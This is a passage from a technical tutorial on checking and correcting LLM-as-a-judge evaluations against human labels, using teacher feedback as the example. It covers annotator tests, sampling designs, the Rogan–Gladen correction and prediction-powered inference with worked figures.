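The estimate is still uncertain because it depends heavily on the three invalid comments that people found among the passed ones. It would have been 50% if they had found one, and 14% if they had found six. For this judge, labeling 50 rejected and 50 passed comments estimates the true negative rate about as precisely as labeling 200 random comments. Labeling 25 rejected and 75 passed comments is as precise as labeling about 250 random ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from the passed group.

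Kim describes the general method as two-stage sampling. The judge scores everything, people label a subsample, and each label gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of drawing that item. The researcher sets these probabilities and so knows the weights exactly. The weights also let the researcher reuse the labels to test a second judge whose verdicts played no part in the sampling.

Uneven sampling doesn't always save many labels. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human ratings for one group of 500 items and 30% for another. To estimate the average rating, the best design uses 33 labeled items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. Uneven sampling saves more when the aim is to count rare errors.

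### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure doesn't say whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge can take the place of a human rater. It works as follows for labels such as valid and invalid:

1. At least three people label the same comments, and the judge labels them too.
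2. The tester leaves out one person, here Teacher A. For each comment, the tester calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the judge and what share agree with Teacher A.
3. The tester counts how often the judge does at least as well as Teacher A, and how often Teacher A does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is higher than Teacher A's share minus a margin, ε. Below 30 comments, a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution replaces the t-test.
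5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other person and adjusts the results for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the tester uses the distance from the other people's scores instead of the share who agree.

If Teacher A approves the warm comment but the judge and the other two teachers reject it, the judge wins on that comment. Suppose that, over 100 comments, the judge wins eight, Teacher A wins 12 and they tie on 80. The judge then does at least as well as Teacher A on 88% of the comments, and Teacher A does at least as well as the judge on 92%. The judge passes with a margin of 0.2 (p = 0.0003) but fails with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.09).

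The margin reflects how much accuracy a user would give up to avoid paying for human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because they are expensive and replacing them saves more, but this also makes the test most lenient when the judge is compared with the most careful human labels.

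A margin of 0.2 is too large when errors are rare. Suppose three teachers agree perfectly that eight of 100 comments are invalid, while the judge marks all 100 as valid. The judge ties with the teachers on 92 comments and loses on eight, so the gap is 0.08. It passes the test at a margin of 0.2, and also at 0.15, without catching any of the errors.

Calderon and colleagues recognize this weakness and give a real example from the SummEval news summaries, where 89% of the human scores for consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B gave similarly lopsided scores and passed on this criterion, although its scores over all four criteria correlated with people's at only 0.12. They propose weighting each item by how rare its label is. In the example with 100 comments, the valid and invalid groups would then count equally, and the judge would lose on half of the total weight, far more than any of the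 suggested margins allows.

The test needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues advise 50 to 100. In their experiments with six models from 2024, judges that could pass at a margin of 0.2 usually did so with fewer than 100 items. Passing at a margin of 0.1 typically took 100 to 150 items, and on three of the ten data sets even the best judge never passed at that margin.

When only one expert is available, a variant compares the judge with less experienced raters to see which agrees better with the expert. A course leader could use it to decide whether the judge or a teaching assistant should label the remaining comments. The comparison would be misleading if the assistants were untrained, because a poor judge might then look like the better choice.

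### AltRA-Test for changing groups of raters

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with one person at a time, so each person has to label a good part of the sample. This is impractical when many teachers each label only a few comments. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that needs at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave them.

AltRA-Test measures whether agreement within a group of raters suffers when the judge replaces one of them. In each of several hundred rounds, a program draws items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and takes three human labels for each item. It calculates the agreement between these labels as Krippendorff's alpha, $R_h$. Then it replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and calculates the agreement again, $R_m$. The judge passes if the following holds in about 95% of the rounds:

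$$R_m - R_h + 0.1 \times (1 - R_h) > 0$$

The last term allows the judge to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If agreement between people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56. If agreement is 0.90, it may fall only to 0.89.

A judge that always gives the most common label is less likely to pass this test, because alpha corrects for chance agreement. If 8% of comments are invalid and alpha among the human raters is 0.60, a judge that marks every comment as valid would reduce alpha to about 0.28.

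Omar and colleagues simulated tasks with four possible labels, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. The test accepted 88% of the better models with 100 items and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse ones. Tasks with only two labels, such as judging whether feedback is valid or invalid, need more items.

They also tried the test on 20 real data sets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110. Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model or prompt.

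The best evidence that passing indicates an accurate judge comes from a set of photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is meaningless if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that guessed at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

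### Errors that people and the judge share

Both tests treat the raters' shared opinion as the truth. If a friendly tone leads three teachers and the judge to approve the warm comment, their agreement counts in the judge's favor. This can happen with real feedback, as when teaching assistants gave high rankings to the partly false GPT-3.5 explanations.

Even when people and the model leaned toward the same wrong labels in one of Omar and colleagues' simulations, models noisier than the people passed less than 5% of the time. But a judge that is no noisier than people can still miss the same things they miss, and human labels alone can't reveal those errors.

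Finding shared errors requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For comments on code, a tester can run the program. For example, f([5, 2]) returns 7, which disproves the warm comment's claim that the function counts numbers. For essays, a tester can plant false statements in otherwise good comments and see whether the judge and the raters notice them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the tester still needs a random sample.

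### Four real designs

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing tool in which GPT-4.1 scores a draft against a rubric and suggests changes. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three judges to check claims made by AI search tools. The table compares these designs with two of the studies above.

| Study | Items labelled | Labelled by more than one person | Agreement between people |
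|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 96 essays | 24 | Alpha 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the criterion |
| Almousa and colleagues | 100 comments | 100 | Kappa 0.68 to 0.72 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 replies | 100 | Kappa 0.54 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 203 claims | 49 | 88% raw agreement |

The iRULER study compared three types of AI feedback by having GPT-4.1 score the essays that students revised. To validate these scores, two experienced writing tutors rated half of the 192 essays without knowing about the types of feedback. Each tutor rated 24 shared essays and 36 others. This design saves work, but 24 essays are too few to estimate the tutors' agreement precisely. Their alpha for content was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.95.

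The judge's weighted kappa with the tutors was 0.88 for the total score, but 0.53 for content and 0.58 for organization. Its scores are therefore more reliable for judging which draft is better overall than for judging whether the content improved.

The published agreement figures also combine all three types of feedback. The study's conclusion depends on the judge scoring each type equally fairly, and one type offered rubric-based revisions written by the same model that did the scoring. The sample had about 32 essays per type, and students had used AI help to revise only about half of those. With 16 essays in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error for a difference in the judge's average error is about 0.7 standard deviations of that error, so the sample could reveal a large bias but not a moderate one.

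Almousa and colleagues chose their sample to suit the alternative annotator test. They added a third rater because the test requires three, and labelled 100 comments because they understood the minimum to be 75, although the paper that introduced the test gives 30. With the margin set at 0.15 or 0.2, every model passed with every prompt, including a Llama 3.1 8B set-up whose kappa with the majority label was only 0.42, so they used 0.1, at which two of 12 set-ups passed. With three raters, the judge has to succeed against two of them, so a small change in one comparison can reverse the verdict.

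The search study drew equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had marked as supported and unsupported. Gemini agreed with the two annotators on 90% and 95% of these claims, but agreement over all claims could differ because the full set has a different mix of supported and unsupported claims. The balanced samples also helped expose leniency in another judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, which missed 21 unsupported claims across the two samples and wrongly flagged nine supported ones.

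### When to repeat the check

A judge needs a new test whenever its model or prompt changes. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so it's worth recording the exact version. The old human labels can be reused if nobody used them to choose the new model or prompt, and the user then only has to run the new judge on the same comments.

A judge's error rates can differ between feedback writers, subjects, languages and types of assignment, so a change in any of these requires new labels. If the definition of the criterion changes, the old labels no longer measure the right quality, and both the raters and the judge have to score the feedback again using the new definition.

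## Correcting a judge's results with human labels

Besides testing a judge, the human labels in a validation sample show how far its scores differ from people's on average. A user can then remove that difference from the results for thousands of unlabelled comments. The correction applies only to averages, such as the share of a model's comments that are valid, and does not change the judge's verdict on any individual comment.

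A judge can fail a check and still be easy to correct. If a judge scores every comment exactly one point higher than a teacher does, the two never agree exactly, but subtracting a point corrects the judge's average. Another judge might pass as many comments as the teacher but choose them at random. Its pass rate needs no correction, but its verdicts add no information to the teacher's labels.

Many researchers report that a judge agrees closely with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when scores have little random noise.

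### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and it works equally well for valid-or-invalid verdicts. It reverses the pass-rate formula from the discussion of leniency. If *g* is the true share of valid comments, that formula can be rearranged:

$$\text{pass rate} = g\,(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1) + (1 - \text{TNR})$$

Solving for *g* gives

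$$g = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

The lenient judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 passed 94.4% of the first writer's comments (94.425% before rounding). The correction recovers the true share:

$$\frac{0.94425 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.19425}{0.21} = 92.5\%$$

This correction works because both rates are exactly right. With a TNR estimate of 0.15, the result would be 86%, and with 0.35 it would be 95%. The result is even more sensitive to errors in the TPR. An estimate of 0.98 would give 84%, and 0.94 would give 102%, which is impossible.

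A random sample of 100 comments from this writer contains only about eight invalid ones, so the TNR estimate can easily be off by that much. The table assumes that the judge actually catches 25% of invalid comments and that the user knows the other two numbers exactly.

| Invalid comments caught, of 8 | Estimated TNR | Corrected share of valid comments | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 139% | 10% |
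| 1 | 12.5% | 81% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 92.5% | 31% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 95% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 50% or more | 97% to 98% | 11% |

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in real data. For a set of film recommendations, the TNR estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### An interval for the corrected share

A corrected share needs an interval that counts both sources of uncertainty, the large set that only the judge has scored and the small set with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in November 2025 and later accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, provide one. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

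$$\frac{1.96}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-g)^2\,\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + g^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

Here *p* is the pass rate on *n* judged comments, and people have labelled $m_0$ comments invalid and $m_1$ valid. One of the adjustments adds one success and one failure to each rate estimated from labels, so two catches out of eight become three out of ten.

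Suppose the lenient judge scores 1,000 comments and people label another 100, of which eight are invalid. The margin of error is then about 22 percentage points. Judging more comments would barely help, because the 1,000 judged comments contribute only a tenth of the variance. About a quarter comes from estimating the TNR and two thirds from estimating the TPR. The TPR contributes more, even though it is estimated from 92 comments and the TNR from only eight, because nearly all of this writer's comments are valid.

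Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of comment:

$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) \sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{TNR}}{1 - \text{TPR}}} \times m_1$$

For the lenient judge, the rule gives about 20 invalid and 80 valid comments out of 100. It assumes that both rates are close to 1, but this judge's TNR is not. Minimizing the full formula gives 15 and 85 instead. Both divisions have a margin of about 21 points, compared with 25 for an even split, so choosing between them matters little. Finding 15 or 20 invalid comments would also require labeling 200 or more random comments, and 200 random labels alone would give a margin of less than 4 points.

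The method works better with more accurate judges. In simulations of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. An ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost always missed it, except where the judge's false passes and false failures cancelled out.

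### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It doesn't need the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all items} + \text{average of (human score} - \text{judge's score)}$$

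Suppose G-Eval scores 1,000 comments from 1 to 5 for guidance, with an average of 3.8, and a teacher scores five of them. Five is far too few in practice but enough to show the arithmetic.

| Comment | G-Eval | Teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **3.6** | **−0.4** |

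The estimate is 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4. It is lower than the teacher's own average of 3.6 because the five comments seem better than usual. G-Eval gave them 4.0 on average, against 3.8 for the whole set, and PPI uses this difference to adjust for chance in which comments were picked.

How far to adjust depends on how well the judge's scores track the teacher's. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

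$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's average on all items} - \text{judge's average on labelled items})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human scores. The best λ is roughly the slope of the line that predicts human scores from the judge's. For the five comments the slope is 0.75, so the estimate becomes 3.6 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 3.45.

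PPI suits G-Eval because it can use scores such as 3.43 directly. The Rogan–Gladen correction would require choosing a cutoff and turning every score into "valid" or "invalid", which would lose the detail that G-Eval's averaging was designed to keep. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that with a tuned λ, the judge and the teacher don't need to use the same scale. The hint's 3.43 can become 0.69 or 0.61 without changing the estimate, provided every comment's score is converted the same way.

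A straight line can still be a poor fit for the relationship between the judge's scores and human scores. Teachers might see little difference between comments that G-Eval scores 3 and 4, but a large one between 4 and 5. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, replace the line with a curve, or with the average human score at each level of the judge's score. In their simulations, all the corrected intervals contained the true average about as often as they should, but these more flexible corrections gave the narrowest intervals when the relationship was curved.

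### How the two corrections compare

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues proved that PPI's variance on yes-or-no labels is always lower than the Rogan–Gladen correction's unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes large samples and randomly chosen labels. The table applies their formulas to the lenient judge, with 1,000 judged comments and 100 labelled ones from a writer whose comments are valid 92.5% of the time.

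| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 22 points |
| PPI | 6.1 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.0 points |

PPI is far better than Rogan–Gladen here but still worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ improves on that baseline by 0.2 points.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and the corrections could use a random tenth of them. The judges were weak, with TPR + TNR between 1.14 and 1.46, where random guessing gives 1. The table shows the average width of the 90% intervals on a scale from 0 to 1.

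| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide rules out almost no win rates. Intervals from raw judge scores were worse in a different way, because in several of the six combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate. Chen and colleagues don't compare these results with intervals from human labels alone. The usual formula gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26 for 41 to 49 labels, so even PPI++ may not have improved on using the labels alone.

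The summary of the ICML version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable. Lee and colleagues demonstrate one exception, which occurs when the labelled set has a different share of valid items from the full set. Suppose someone labels 50 valid and 50 invalid comments by the first writer. The lenient judge passes 85.5% of them, but only 50% are valid, so PPI subtracts 35.5 points from the writer's pass rate and estimates that 59% of the writer's comments are valid. Rogan–Gladen still gives 92.5%, because it only needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Weighting each label by its chance of selection, as described for validation samples, corrects the PPI estimate if those chances are known.

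### One correction for two writers

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, but rates measured once can't be reused for every model that writes feedback if the judge treats those models differently, as a judge with self-preference does. In the following example, a judge scores its own comments and another model's. It passes 96% of valid comments from both, but catches fewer of its own invalid ones.

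| | Judge's own comments | Other model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Truly valid | 75% | 80% |
| True negative rate | 10% | 25% |
| Pass rate | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| Corrected with the other model's rates | 92.9% | 80.0% |

The true pass rate of the judge's comments is 5 points lower, but the judge's raw scores put them 2.7 points ahead, and the correction widens that lead to 12.9 points. Applying the same correction to both pass rates divides the gap between them by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.21 here. This makes the gap larger but can't change its sign, so a gap with the wrong sign looks more convincing after correction.

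Epidemiologists have long known this problem from medical tests that are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their result to LLM judges. The bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the judge's average signed errors for the two groups, not on its overall accuracy. In the example, the judge overrates its own comments by 19.5 points and the other model's by 11.8. The 7.7-point difference turns a true deficit of 5 points into a lead of 2.7.

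*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology exam questions. TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
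| Correct answers | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The shared correction gives a wrong result with too narrow an interval. Using separate rates avoids this false precision, but the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the direction right, but it estimates the lead at three times its true size, and its interval just misses the true value. A judge's preference for models from its own family doesn't explain the result, because a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked an older Gemma model below Qwen.

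Fiedler recommends reporting TPR + TNR − 1 for each system, with an interval for the difference between them. If that interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share a correction, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied (+0.003), and the difference between their rates wasn't significant for either judge. Yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma behind by 0.089, with an interval that excluded zero.

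Comparing two writers fairly therefore requires human labels for both. Gao and colleagues apply PPI directly to the difference between two systems' scores, which they calculate for each labelled item from the human scores and again from the automatic scores. They tested this on six sets of machine translations. The 95% intervals based on one LLM-based metric's raw scores contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

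Labeling both systems' outputs for the same inputs also helps, since some inputs are harder than others. When Gao and colleagues used different inputs for each system, the variance of the human-only comparison rose by 16% to 181%, depending on the data set. For feedback, people would rate both models' comments on the same essays. With few labels, the standard significance test for PPI can be too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test as more reliable.

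### How many labels a judge can save

The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones. If a study would need $n^*$ labels without a judge, then even with unlimited judged comments it needs at least

$$n^* \times (1 - \rho^2)$$

Kim derives this minimum, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. The table applies it to a study that would need 200 labels.

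| Correlation with human scores | Labels saved | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (the lenient judge) | 6% | 188 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 168 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 128 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 72 |

In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.70, so the minimum is 60 labels. The study needs 65 labels if the judge scores 2,000 items, and about 100 if it scores 400. Arawjo's rule is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2.

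GPT-4o's correlation of 0.27 with human ratings of tutor replies would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 7%. For a comparison between two writers, the reduction depends on how well the judge's score differences correlate with people's, as Gao and colleagues show. That correlation may be lower, because a judge's scores can correlate well with people's just because both are lower for essays that are hard to comment on, even if the judge can't pick the better of two comments on the same essay.

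Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no scores no other unbiased method can beat this limit, as long as people label a random sample and the method uses only the scores. They then ask how high the correlation can be when a judge evaluates a model at least as good as itself. Let *b* be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that are truly correct, and let *A* be the share of verdicts on which the judge agrees with the correct labels. Their theorem is

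$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

Under this condition, a judge can at best halve the number of labels.

For feedback, *b* is the share of valid comments. A rule that passes every comment has this same accuracy, so the condition covers any judge that is no more accurate than that rule. The lenient judge meets the condition for the first writer and saves far less than half.

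A judge that often agrees with humans may still save few human labels. In the first kappa example, raw agreement was 90%, but the judge's verdicts had a correlation of −0.05 with the teacher's, so using the judge would save less than 1% of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With yes-or-no verdicts, the largest possible saving in human labels stayed below half, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem isn't specific to that generation of models, but a better judge may not meet its condition. This is most likely when checking a comment is much easier than writing one, or when a strong model judges a cheap one. Choosing more carefully which items to label may also help somewhat. Graded judge scores saved more labels than yes-or-no verdicts, but when the human labels are yes-or-no,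 PPI has the same limit of one half under a similar condition.

### When human labels alone are better

PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone if λ has its best value, but users have to estimate λ from the same small set of labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what this costs. For normally distributed scores and a very large judged set, PPI++ beats *n* human labels only if

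$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 2}}$$

Cross-fitting is safer but requires a higher correlation. It splits the labels in half, estimates λ on one half and the average on the other, and then swaps the halves.

| Human labels | Correlation needed | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

These thresholds are low, but a judge that only just passes them brings almost no benefit. With very small samples, the standard 95% interval for PPI++ can also be too narrow, because the method estimates λ and the margin of error from the same labels. On protein structure data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that this interval contained the true value only 87% of the time.

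The Rogan–Gladen correction has much stricter requirements. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal and people label a large random sample, both rates must be at least 85% under Lee and colleagues' formula for the correction to beat human labels alone, even when half the comments are valid. When 92.5% are valid, both must be about 94%. None of the 14 judges in the study of Python feedback had a TNR close to that.

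Two tests on real data found little benefit from adding a judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges with workers' ratings. Its prediction-assisted estimates typically varied as much as estimates from human labels alone, and their intervals were wider at every labelling budget. *The RAT* (2026) started with 200 human-labelled samples from a question-answering system and added up to 5,000 labelled only by a judge. The judge accepted so many wrong outputs that the extra labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

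Neither correction removes mistakes in the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for these mistakes when the teachers' error rates are known, but the adjustment assumes that the judge and the teachers err independently, which would be false if a warm tone misled both.

Human labels alone are the better choice when there are only a few dozen of them, when the judge's correlation with people is weak, or when nearly all the comments are valid and the judge is lenient. A small pilot can show whether any of these conditions holds. The user should choose the method before seeing the final results, because picking the narrowest interval afterwards makes the result look more certain than it is.
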